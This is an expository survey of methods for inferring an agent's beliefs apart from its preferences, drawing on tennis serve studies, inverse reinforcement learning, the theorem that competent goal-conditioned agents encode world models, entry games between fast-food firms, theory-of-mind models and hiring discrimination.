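A host who knew Dan's tastes could have worked out why he still preferred juice after the wine became alcohol-free. Write *h* for the probability that Dan gives to wine causing a hangover. Juice is worth 1 to him, wine 9 and a hangover −10, and β = 0.9, so the softmax formula gives

log π(juice) − log π(wine) = 1 − (9 − 9*h*) = 9*h* − 8

Dan drinks juice on 73% of evenings, which makes the left-hand side 1, so *h* = 1. The host can conclude that Dan is still certain of a hangover and hasn't heard about the new wine.

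This works only if the host is right about Dan's tastes. A host who thought that wine was worth 5 to Dan would solve 9*h* − 4 = 1 and conclude that Dan gives a hangover a probability of only 5/9. The error in the inferred belief (4/9) is the error in the reward (4) divided by the discounted loss from a hangover (9). A given mistake about tastes therefore distorts the inferred belief less when more depends on the outcome.

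Dan's belief is a single unknown number, but a world model usually contains many more unknowns than a reward function. With five states and two actions, there are ten rewards and 40 free transition probabilities, but the policy consists of only five numbers. An observer who knows the utility therefore needs either strong assumptions about the beliefs or behaviour under many different goals. Games come closest to having a known utility, because their rules define the payoffs. In chess, as Rawat and Rust note, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Some artificial agents can be given goals as instructions, so an observer can vary the goal and see how their behaviour changes.

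### What tennis players believe about their serves

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) inferred what leading professionals believe about their own serves. In tennis, the server starts each point by hitting the ball into a box across the net, and gets a second attempt if the first misses. The same player keeps serving until one side has won at least four points and leads by two, which completes a service game. The data come from the Match Charting Project, an online database whose contributors record matches serve by serve. They typically cover 100 to 200 service games for each pair of players, and 523 for Roger Federer serving to Rafael Nadal.

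The study assumes that the server wants only to win the service game. On each serve, the player chooses to aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The player has two beliefs about each direction: how likely the serve is to land in, and how likely the player is to win the point if it does. For a server who thinks one point at a time,

value of a second serve = P(in) × P(win, given in)

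value of a first serve = P(in) × P(win, given in) + [1 − P(in)] × value of the second serve

Both beliefs may depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went, since a player may serve better, or a receiver return better, when a direction repeats. Choices follow the softmax formula, with a noise level λ in place of σ.

Nadal's second serves to Novak Djokovic went to the body 54% of the time, to the left 41% and to the right 5%. If we ignore the score and previous serves, the model implies that Nadal thought the body was the best target and the right the worst, with believed values that differ by λ × log(0.54/0.05), or about 2.4λ. A win is already worth 1 here, so the observer can't also set λ to 1, as with σ, and has to treat λ as another unknown. Halving both λ and every believed chance of winning once the serve is in would not change any of the choice probabilities in the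 point-by-point model. The observer can therefore infer from the directions alone which serves a player thinks are better, but estimating how much better also requires other assumptions.

The match record shows how often each kind of serve won. If serves to the left won more often, a well-informed server would use them more, and the receiver would guard that side until the advantage disappeared. When both players choose well and the server mixes all three directions, each direction should give the server the same chance of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. A server who wants to win but keeps using a worse direction about as often as a better one apparently doesn't know which is better.

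Poor planning could produce the same pattern, so the study compared three decision rules and let the beliefs vary under each. A server who considered only the current serve would have no reason to treat first and second serves differently, but real servers do: Djokovic aimed 12% of first serves and 46% of second serves at Andy Murray's body. A server who planned the whole game would have had to be far more pessimistic than the record justified to serve as the players did. The rule that fit best in most cases was trying to win the current point. Given the beliefs this rule implied, planning further ahead would have added almost nothing to the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players lose games mainly because their beliefs are wrong, not because they fail to optimise. This conclusion depends on the decision rule, since the same serves imply different beliefs under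 different rules.

With the best sequence of directions, Nadal would win an estimated 91.5% of service games against Djokovic instead of 71%. If points were independent, that would be equivalent to winning 71% of points on serve instead of 59%. Even small errors matter, because the scoring system magnifies their effect. A player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of service games instead of 50%. Anderson and colleagues found significant gains for all 94 combinations of server, receiver and surface for which they had enough data.

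Anderson and colleagues calculated these gains by assuming that the receiver doesn't adapt. The best sequence always uses the same direction in the same situation, so an opponent would eventually learn it, and they don't advise players to adopt it. A more cautious strategy that still mixes directions also raised the chance of winning significantly. Choosing the best of several noisy estimates also exaggerates the gain, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. The gains remained when they recalculated the results for many plausible values of the true probabilities. But they centred those values on the original estimates, so this check can't remove any exaggeration already in those estimates.

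Other evidence suggests that men's beliefs are more accurate. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to equal. Anderson and colleagues argue that their test is more powerful because it follows particular pairs of players through whole games and includes serves to the body. Errors that differ from one pair to another can also cancel out in pooled data. The case for false beliefs is therefore stronger for particular match-ups than for professionals in general.

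### A false belief or a taste for rallies

Professional players have strong reasons to want to win, but they may want other things too. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same database to study how much risk servers take. A risky serve misses more often but is harder to return, while a safe serve leads to more rallies. Dupuy assumes that players know their chances and optimise perfectly, and explains lost points by a preference for winning in rallies. If an outright win is worth 1 and a win in a rally is worth *b*, the server maximises

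P(win outright) + *b* × P(win in a rally)

Dupuy estimates that *b* is above 1 for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76. Without this preference, players would win 0.4 percentage points more of their service points and 2.4 percentage points more of their matches. At the 2025 US Open, that would have raised their expected prize money by about $33,000.

The same formula describes a server who cares only about winning but overestimates the chance of winning a rally by a factor of *b*. Suppose a risky second serve lands in 80% of the time, and the server then wins outright 30% of the time and in a rally 35% of the time, for a total of 0.8 × 0.65 = 52%. A safe serve lands in 95% of the time, and the server then wins outright 12% of the time and in a rally 41% of the time, for a total of about 50%. With *b* = 1.2, the server expects to win in a rally after 49% of safe serves that land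 in, instead of 41%. The formula then gives 0.576 for the risky serve and 0.581 for the safe one, so the server plays safe. A server who estimated the chances correctly but valued a rally win at 1.2 times an outright win would make the same choice.

Dupuy supports the preference explanation with players' remarks about enjoying the game and with their training. Top players spend about 90% of practice time on rallies, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. But players who overestimated the value of rallies would also practise them too much. A better test would be to show players their own win rates for safe and risky serves. Those with false beliefs should then take more risk, while those who enjoy rallies should not change how they serve. The same test would help with serve directions, where a player may also have preferences that the win-only assumption leaves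 out.

### Where players say they aim and where they serve

Inferring a belief from a choice also requires knowing what the agent chose. A professional can usually hit a target as broad as left, right or body, but an exact target is harder to infer from where the ball lands. In *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis*, Chan, Fearing and colleagues (2021) estimated how often players aim at each part of the court from the share of simulated shots that landed there. They expected most misses to cancel out and the approximation to be weakest near the lines.

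In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight members of a university men's team directly where they thought it was best to aim four kinds of serve. An assistant marked each target with tape, and the players hit 567 serves at these targets, facing a returner who didn't know which one was next. The researchers measured where each ball bounced and estimated the centre and spread of each player's serves, allowing for those that hit the net. They then calculated the best place to aim given that spread. Aiming close to the line makes the serve harder to return, but a less accurate player has to aim further inside.

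Eight players, four kinds of serve and two attempts gave 64 cases to compare. In 57 of them, the taped target was closer to the lines than the centre of the player's serves. The difference was greatest on second serves, even though every player had said he would use the same targets for first and second serves. In 44 cases, the centre was closer to the lines than the estimated best target, but the centres were much nearer to the best targets than the tape was.

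The players' apparent beliefs therefore depend on whether the observer uses the taped targets or the centres of their serves. The taped targets would suit more accurate players, which suggests that these players overestimate their accuracy. The centres suggest a much smaller error and better predict where the next serve will land. But a player may aim away from the tape to allow for a habitual error, so the centre may not be what he has in mind either. The estimated best targets depend on a model of rallies between professionals at the Australian Open, which may not suit students, but the difference between the tape and the serves doesn't depend on that model.

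### An agent that takes instructions

The tennis studies had to infer beliefs from behaviour under a single goal. Richens and colleagues consider a goal-conditioned agent, which accepts any goal from a large set. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can chain these into sequences, or offer two sequences and let the agent succeed by completing either one. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

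The theorem requires the agent to be competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and doesn't act at random. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities must not change. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent plans or has consistent preferences.

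Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. The observer wants to recover this 30% from the robot's behaviour, and gives it a choice between two ways to succeed:

- Press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens. It can only choose the more likely alternative, and the first button it presses shows which one it chose.

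| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The observer repeats the question with larger and larger *k*. A robot that always chooses the better alternative switches to red at *k* = 3, the median number of openings, so the observer estimates the door's probability as 3/10. The repeated pushes replace Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel, because the observer can calculate how the median depends on the probability.

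A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other. It could press red at *k* = 2 or still press blue at *k* = 3, so it may switch from blue to red at 2, 3 or 4. At *k* = 1 and *k* = 4, the alternatives are too unequal for it to choose the worse one.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Each push adds two steps to the goal, getting into position to push and seeing the result, and the button adds one more. A goal with 25 pushes therefore has depth 51. If P is the true transition probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

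√( 2P(1 − P) / [(*n* − 1)(1 − δ)] )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and *n* = 51, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Reducing the limit to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001. If the agent achieves only a quarter of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.75), the limit rises to 0.2 at depth 51 and returns to 0.1 at depth 201. An agent that often fails at long tasks must therefore still encode an accurate model if its success rate stays at least a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

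The guarantee is weak for rare events. For P = 0.001 and an optimal agent at depth 51, the limit on the error is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can be competent at goals of this depth without distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand accident from an impossible one.

No such guarantee exists for an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal at every one-step goal puts no limits on any transition probability. For example, a robot with two ways of pushing a door only needs to know which is more likely to open it on the next push. If both work equally well, either choice is optimal, whether the door opens 1% of the time or 99%.

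### Extracting the model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and then questioned them with a simpler procedure. It finds how many failures in a row the agent considers about as likely as a given number of successes in a row. Each agent planned with an explicit model, but the procedure used only the agents' choices.

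| Steps of experience | Average error with goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked well for agents that did well on average. For the least experienced agents, the average error stayed near 0.155 as the goals got deeper, probably because deeper goals give a more precise measurement of an agent's own model but can't correct errors in that model.

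Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act at random, provided that δ is below one half. If δ were one half, the robot could toss a coin between red and blue for every *k*. It would then succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. When δ is below one half, the error still shrinks as the goals get deeper, but the limit on it is looser than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and 25 pushes, the limit is 0.21 instead of 0.11.

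The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the full state. It applies even to an agent that sees nothing, because the goals in the proof need very little skill. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary, and it doesn't have to notice whether the door opened. Its only real decision is which button to press first. It can choose well only if its policy already reflects the probability that the door opens, even if the agent could never have learned that probability by observation. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state and ignoring how long they take. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without any information about the door.

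Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent must be good at. It is enough to compare a run of successes with a run of failures, as in the experiments, instead of every way of getting at most *k* openings. For an optimal agent that doesn't randomise, the error then falls roughly as 1/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

An agent can be competent at many goals without knowing what causes what within a single step. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. A robot can use this pattern to plan well without knowing which causes the other. But if someone breaks the thermometer, the robot needs to know that the reading depends on the temperature. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting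 to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. This difference matters for predicting how an agent will behave after its environment changes.

### The agent's model or the true one

Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the door opens on 70% of pushes. When asked about *k* = 6, it presses blue, which succeeds 1% of the time, even though red would succeed 99% of the time. The robot is far from competent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the door's true probability. But if the observer runs the procedure anyway, the robot switches to red at *k* = 7, and the estimate is 0.7, which matches the robot's belief.

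The same answers can therefore describe either the environment or the agent's beliefs, depending on what the observer assumes. Richens and colleagues assume the agent is competent because they want to show what it must have learned to succeed. They note that if the observer instead assumes the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model. The proof and the limit on the error stay the same, with the agent's probabilities replacing the true ones. This assumption about the agent's choices is weaker than Savage's axioms, which require consistent preferences among all acts.

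| Method | What it assumes | What it recovers | What happens if a belief is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | The server wants only to win and chooses well by their own beliefs | The server's beliefs | They differ from the match record |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent succeeds nearly as often as possible | The true transition probabilities | The agent fails, and the guarantee no longer applies |
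| Richens and colleagues, with the alternative assumption | The agent's choices are nearly optimal by its own model | The agent's model | It differs from the measured transition probabilities |

To find an agent's false beliefs, an observer has to assume what the agent's goal is without assuming that the agent achieves it, and needs a separate record of how the world works. Competence is easier to verify than a goal, because the observer can count successes. But assuming that an agent is competent at a set of goals rules out large errors in its beliefs about the transitions those goals involve. The theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes the information in the recovered model, so neither assumption shows that the agent plans with that model.

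All three versions also assume that the agent has adopted the goal. A robot that likes pressing the red button will switch too early, and the observer will underestimate how often it thinks the door opens. Swapping the buttons reverses the error, so a difference between the two estimates would reveal the preference.

Swapping won't reveal whether a robot cares more about success when the door opens often, just as Ben cares more about money when it rains. But repetition greatly reduces the resulting error. Suppose success is worth four times as much to the robot if the door opens more than *k* times. With ten pushes, a robot that correctly believes the door opens 30% of the time will switch at *k* = 4 instead of 3, giving an estimate of 0.4. With 1,000 pushes, it will switch at about 312, giving an estimate of 0.312. The proportion of pushes that open the door then varies so little that the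 fourfold difference in value changes the robot's choice only when *k* is very close to the median. This method therefore avoids much of the problem with bets on the weather, but only for events that the agent can expect to repeat many times.

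## Recovering both from sequences of actions

An observer who knows neither an agent's utility nor its beliefs has far more to find out than a policy can show. Take a problem with three states and two actions. The policy supplies three free numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. The reward function has six, one for each action in each state. The beliefs have twelve, because each of the six pairs of state and action has three possible next states, whose probabilities must add up to 1. The discount factor brings the unknowns to 19. (Rawat and Rust's formula gives 22, because it counts all 18 transition probabilities but only three of the rewards.)

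Any method for recovering both the utility and the beliefs has to get the other 16 numbers from assumptions or further data. This shortfall is larger in problems with more states, because the number of values in the policy grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number in the beliefs grows with the square of it.

### Learning the rewards and the terrain together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set the problem out in a general form. They gave separate parameters to the agent's reward function, the agent's world model and the true transition probabilities, and looked for the values that make the whole record most probable:

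probability of the record = product over steps of π(action) × P(next state)

The policy π depends on the reward function and the agent's world model, while P depends only on the true transition probabilities. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about what it wants and expects, and their results are evidence about how the environment actually responds.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's world model was correct, so they had only one set of transition probabilities to estimate. A simulated traveller crossed a satellite map on which moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Its reward for each square depended on the square's brightness and whether it was the goal. A traveller that goes round a forest evidently expects moves there to fail often, so its detour is evidence about moves it never tried. By using the traveller's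 choices as well as their results, the method estimated the transition probabilities more accurately than was possible from the results alone. It also predicted the traveller's moves on a second map better than two existing methods did.

The detour has another possible explanation, however. Forest is usually dark on a satellite image, so the traveller may go round it because dark squares are worth less. The observer can tell these explanations apart only by assuming that one set of probabilities covers all the forest, that the reward function has only two weights, and that the traveller knows how often moves fail. The experiments show how to make good use of scarce data about an agent that knows its world, but not that the method can find a false belief.

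In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried a version that allowed the agent's beliefs to be wrong and learned them together with the rewards. It did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first and then the rewards.

### Starting with tasks whose goals are known

Reddy and colleagues learn the beliefs first. They watch an agent perform tasks with known rewards and find the world model that makes its actions most probable under the softmax policy. They then keep this world model fixed and infer the reward function in a new task. Separating beliefs from rewards this way requires that the agent have the same beliefs in the new task as in the earlier ones.

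Watching an agent do one known task is seldom enough to identify its beliefs. Suppose a player has to steer a craft to a target on the left and presses the right-hand button. The player may believe that this button moves the craft left, but a belief that it carries the craft straight to the target from anywhere would explain the press just as well. Using several targets in different places rules out the second explanation, because one button can't lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the results the agent might expect to those that some action could really produce, which helped when the agent's beliefs were close to the truth.

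In tests on simulated users with badly distorted world models, the method recovered those models accurately, and its accuracy improved with more tasks. Using these models, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method then inferred the right rewards, which it had failed to do under the assumption that the users' beliefs were correct.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Nine landing sites gave nine tasks with a known goal. The method could adjust seven settings of the game's physics, and the players' actions made most sense in a game slower than the real one. This matches how they played, since they crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Reddy and colleagues then had a program infer where each player expected an action to take the craft and carry out the action that would actually take it there.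 With this help, players crashed less and landed more often. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the help and 2.75 without it.

The recovered model was useful, but it may not describe what the player believes. Someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower than it is. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would suit such a player whatever they believed about gravity. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version. Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting how someone will play the same game tomorrow, but it would matter to a teacher deciding whether to explain the physics or let the player practise.

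### What a deadline reveals

Researchers who work with ordinary records can rarely set tasks, but they can sometimes use a deadline. Suppose office workers choose each day between the canteen and a café. Each café lunch comes with a scratch card that may win a voucher for a much better meal there the next day. The workers know that the café will close for good on Friday evening, so Friday's cards are worthless and Friday's choices depend only on taste. Thursday's choices also depend on how likely the workers think a card is to win.

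On Friday, 27% of workers without a voucher and 95% of those with one go to the café. If a canteen lunch is worth 0 either way, the softmax formula makes the value of each situation −log π(canteen). That is 0.3 without a voucher and 3.0 with one, so a voucher is worth about 2.7. On Thursday, 59% of workers without a voucher go to the café. Write *q* for their probability that a card wins. If we ignore discounting over a single day, then

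log(0.59/0.41) = log(0.27/0.73) + *q* × 2.7

The left-hand side is about 0.36 and the first term on the right is about −1, so *q* is 0.5. If only one card in ten really wins, the workers are far too hopeful.

In *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2018) proved that choices made as a deadline approaches can identify both preferences and beliefs much more generally. Their main condition is that neither changes from one period to the next, so that only the approaching deadline can explain a change in behaviour. They also assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences on each choice. The observer needn't see the last period, although the method needs fewer periods if that one is included. If people fall into a few types with different beliefs, the method can still work, but it may need a longer record.

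The method's main condition is that workers do not learn. If fewer workers go to the café on Thursday than on Wednesday, the method attributes the whole drop to the coming closure, though some workers may have scratched enough losing cards to lose hope of winning.

Where there is no deadline, An and colleagues use an additional state variable that enters utility linearly and whose transitions the observer knows. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, describe the condition as accurate beliefs about one of the state variables. The observer still has to assume that agents are right about that variable, but not that all their beliefs are accurate.

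An and colleagues applied their method to a long-running American survey to study whether women took paid work. They sorted household incomes into low, medium and high. They inferred from the women's choices that those in low-income households overestimated the chance that their income would rise, and those in high-income households overestimated the chance that it would fall. With accurate beliefs, more women in low- and medium-income households would have worked, and fewer in high-income households. The researchers had no record of what the women expected, so the inference depends on the assumption that the women's beliefs and tastes stayed the same.

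Estimating the discount factor, which An and colleagues take as known, requires a different kind of evidence. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe studies that use something affecting later rewards but not present ones. For example, a textbook's resale price doesn't change how useful the book is this term, so a student who will pay more for a book with a high resale price must care about the future. In 2009 Judith Chevalier and Austan Goolsbee found strong evidence that students do care about it. But a student who ignores resale prices may be impatient or may not expect to find a buyer, so researchers using this method need to know the students' beliefs. Even then, more than one discount factor may fit the evidence.

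### What Burger King believed about McDonald's

When a few firms share a market, each firm's decisions depend on what it believes the others will do. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, looks for a variable that affects one firm's costs or revenue but has no direct effect on its rivals' profits. A rival then has reason to respond to the variable only because it helps predict what that firm will do.

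Suppose Burger King is deciding whether to open in a town. Let *m* be its gain from opening if McDonald's stays out, *c* the amount it loses if McDonald's opens too, and *b* its probability that McDonald's will open. Without any thought for later years,

log π(open) − log π(stay out) = *m* − *c* × *b*

McDonald's is likelier to open near its existing restaurants. If those restaurants don't affect Burger King's profit in the new town, they can affect its decision only through *b*. Here are some invented figures for three kinds of town:

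| Distance from existing McDonald's restaurants | How often McDonald's opens | How often Burger King opens | Burger King's log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 35% | −0.6 |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Far | 20% | 50% | 0 |

Accurate beliefs would fall by 0.3 from near to middling towns and by another 0.3 from middling to far ones. The log ratio would then rise by the same amount each time, whatever *m* and *c* are. Instead, it rises by 0.6 and then does not change, so at least one belief is false.

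To find out which one, the observer has to know two of the beliefs. If Burger King is right about near and middling towns, then *m* − 0.8*c* = −0.6 and *m* − 0.5*c* = 0, which gives *c* = 2 and *m* = 1. In far towns, 1 − 2*b* = 0, so Burger King thinks McDonald's will open half the time, when it actually opens one time in five. An observer who assumed accurate beliefs everywhere would fit a straight line to the three points and estimate *c* at 1. They would underestimate how much Burger King minds competition, because they wouldn't know that it misses its chance in far towns by expecting too much competition there.

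Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, proved that this reasoning also works when firms look ahead, and applied it to McDonald's and Burger King in the United Kingdom. Their application assumes that a rival's network of restaurants in the previous year has no direct effect on a firm's profit, although the firm's own network does. It also assumes that each firm has accurate beliefs about places close to its rival's network, while its beliefs about places further away may be wrong. They found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming they were unbiased made competition look much less harmful than it was. Aguirregabiria reports that, in the same data, Burger King's openings depended on its own existing restaurants but hardly at all on those of McDonald's.

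The result depends mostly on the condition about nearby towns. If Burger King in the invented example really put the chance of a McDonald's in a near town at 65% instead of 80%, the same choices would imply *c* = 4. Aguirregabiria observes that firms are more likely to have biased beliefs in new markets and after changes in regulation, and the data come from the early years of British fast food. A firm plausibly understands its rival best on the rival's home ground, but we can't confirm this from the choices.

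### Walking past the first food truck

Psychologists who study how people infer one another's thoughts often fill the gap with prior probabilities. In their approach, Bayesian theory of mind, the observer uses Bayes' rule to weigh combinations of beliefs and utility:

P(beliefs and utility, given actions) ∝ P(actions, given beliefs and utility) × P(beliefs) × P(utility)

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this idea with animations of a student looking for lunch. The campus has two parking spaces for food trucks, and either may hold a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican truck. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, but a building hides the other space. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most viewers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican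 truck might be behind the building, although it never appears.

A single choice couldn't have revealed this much. By turning back, the student shows a preference for Korean food over Lebanese. By walking on in the first place, the student shows a hope of something better than Korean, which leaves only Mexican. The strengths of the hope and the preference are harder to separate. Walking on is worthwhile if

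P(Mexican truck is there) × [*u*(Mexican) − *u*(Korean)] > cost of the walk

A student who believes there is a 60% chance of finding the Mexican truck and would gain 2 from it has the same reason to walk on as one who believes the chance is 30% and would gain 4, because the expected gain is 1.2 in both cases. Seeing the student walk on therefore doesn't change the relative odds of these two explanations from the prior.

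Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum asked viewers to rate the animated student's desires and beliefs. The model's inferences were close to the viewers' ratings, and closer for desires than for beliefs. This is good evidence about how people infer desires and beliefs, but it doesn't show that they infer them correctly, because the animated student had no real desires or beliefs to compare with the ratings.

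A researcher has to build such a model by hand for each new situation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave this work to a language model, which reads a description of events, proposes a few possible beliefs and goals, and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. The program starts with a small set of mental variables and adds another only if this raises a score:

score = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

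The program answered several sets of test questions about people's thoughts better than earlier methods had. But the score it uses to choose a model can favour one that gives a confident answer only because it ignores possible false beliefs. Suppose the agent in the corridor goes north, where the tea is. A model that leaves out beliefs, and so treats them as correct, implies with certainty that the agent wants tea. Adding beliefs as a variable would allow for an agent who wants coffee but is wrong about the doors. The answer would be less certain and the model larger, so the score would fall and the program would leave beliefs out. It avoids this mistake only if the language model includes beliefs in its first proposal.

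In both the animations and the stories, the observer knows what the agent could see, and so has to infer only the agent's initial belief.

### Stopping short in the dark

An agent's senses are often unreliable, so the observer knows what was there but not exactly what the agent perceived. Neuroscientists use a method called inverse rational control in such cases. They assume that the agent acts rationally given its own model of its senses and movements, which may be wrong, and then look for the model and the utility that make the recorded movements most probable.

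For example, someone walks through a dark room towards a lamp that has just gone out, and stops too soon. The walker may find each step an effort, or may overestimate the distance covered. Suppose the walker believes they have covered *g* metres for every real metre, and wants to keep two things small: the square of the distance they think remains, and an effort of *c* for each metre they think they have walked. The best place to stop is then

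real distance walked = (distance to the lamp − *c*/2) / *g*

If the walker stops after 3 metres when the lamp is 4 metres away, and after 6.2 metres when it is 8 metres away, the two equations give *g* = 1.25 and *c* = 0.5, which means the walker overestimates distance by a quarter and dislikes walking.

This answer depends on the form of the effort cost. If effort instead grows with the square of the distance, at a rate *k*, the walker stops after

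(distance to the lamp) / [*g* × (1 + *k*)]

A walker who misjudges distance but doesn't mind effort (*g* = 1.25, *k* = 0) will always stop in the same place as one who judges distance correctly but does mind effort (*g* = 1, *k* = 0.25). Adding lamps at more distances won't distinguish the two, but a dim light on the floor might, because it would correct the walker's sense of distance without changing the effort.

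### Asking the agent

An observer can also ask people what they expect. As An and colleagues recount, Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should include people's stated expectations in their models of decisions. If someone says they have a 30% chance of living to 85, the observer doesn't have to infer that belief from their actions.

Such answers can change how we interpret behaviour. An and colleagues cite a study that compared people's stated chances of survival with official statistics. The errors in people's estimates led the young to save 30% less and retirees to spend their savings 15% more slowly. An observer who assumed accurate beliefs might have concluded that the young were impatient and that the retirees wanted to leave money to their children.

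People can also predict their own choices. In a model of teachers' careers, van der Klaauw (2011) used the occupations people expected to have in future. If people correctly foresee what they would do, given what they know now, their answers are like extra observations of their policy. The answers therefore help the observer estimate the policy's three numbers but give no direct information about the twelve beliefs. To separate belief from utility, it is more useful to ask people what they think will happen if they stay in teaching and if they leave.

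Surveys of expectations are rare, and nobody can run one for the past. People also don't always act on what they say. The students who taped their targets on a tennis court, for example, served somewhere else. Paying for accurate answers can distort them if people have a stake in the outcome, unless the observer can find a suitable proxy. But a few good answers may be enough. In the Burger King example, two known beliefs identified the rest, and *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* allows the observer to get such beliefs from a survey instead of assuming that they are accurate.

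### Two employers with the same hiring gap

The difference between a false belief and a dislike is especially important in discrimination. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) describes an employer at a job fair who hires people for a task that may go well or badly. Candidates from two groups are equally likely to do it well, but the employer hires fewer people from one group because the employer either mistakenly believes they are worse at the task or prefers the other group.

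Each employer in the table follows a softmax policy and values not hiring at 0. Both value a success by someone from group A at 1 and a failure at −1.

| | Mistaken employer | Prejudiced employer |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of success, group A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Believed chance of success, group B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utility of a success or a failure, group B | 1 or −1 | 0.6 or −1.4 |
| Share of group A hired | 50% | 50% |
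| Share of group B hired | 40% | 40% |
| Share of group B hired if the stakes double | 31% | 40% |
| Share of group B hired once the employer knows the true chances | 50% | 40% |

The hiring records are identical. Outcome data show that half the people hired from each group succeed, so no real difference in performance justifies the gap, but these data don't show which employer is which.

Changing the decision can distinguish the mistaken employer from the prejudiced one. If a success earns twice as much and a failure costs twice as much, the mistaken employer has more to fear from group B and hires even fewer of its members. The prejudiced employer's dislike hasn't changed, so the share stays at 40%. Duraj proves that choices from a wide enough range of options, together with the outcomes, identify an agent's beliefs and utility and show where the beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes state-independent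 utility, an assumption Ben violated when he bet on the rain. An employer who has more use for money after a failure could mislead the observer in the same way.

Telling the employer the truth is often simpler. Once both employers know that the two groups do equally well, the mistaken one hires them at the same rate and the prejudiced one doesn't. The comparison works only if the employer accepts the information. If the mistaken employer only half believes it and moves their estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, the share of group B hired rises to 45%, and an observer who assumed full acceptance would mistake the remaining gap for prejudice. Asking the employer afterwards how likely each group is to succeed would help prevent this error. A gap may also remain because of another belief the information didn't address, such as that people from group B will soon leave.

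### Checking the answer

A researcher can test a method on simulated agents whose utility and beliefs are known. An and colleagues did this and found that their method worked well with moderate amounts of data. It also worked when the agents had accurate beliefs, so it doesn't find errors where there are none. When the agents' beliefs were false but the researchers assumed they were accurate, the researchers inferred the wrong utilities.

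Simulated agents usually satisfy the assumptions of the method they are used to test, so success shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold. It is worth also simulating some agents that break them, such as café workers who lose hope as they scratch more losing cards, to see how large an error this causes and in which direction.

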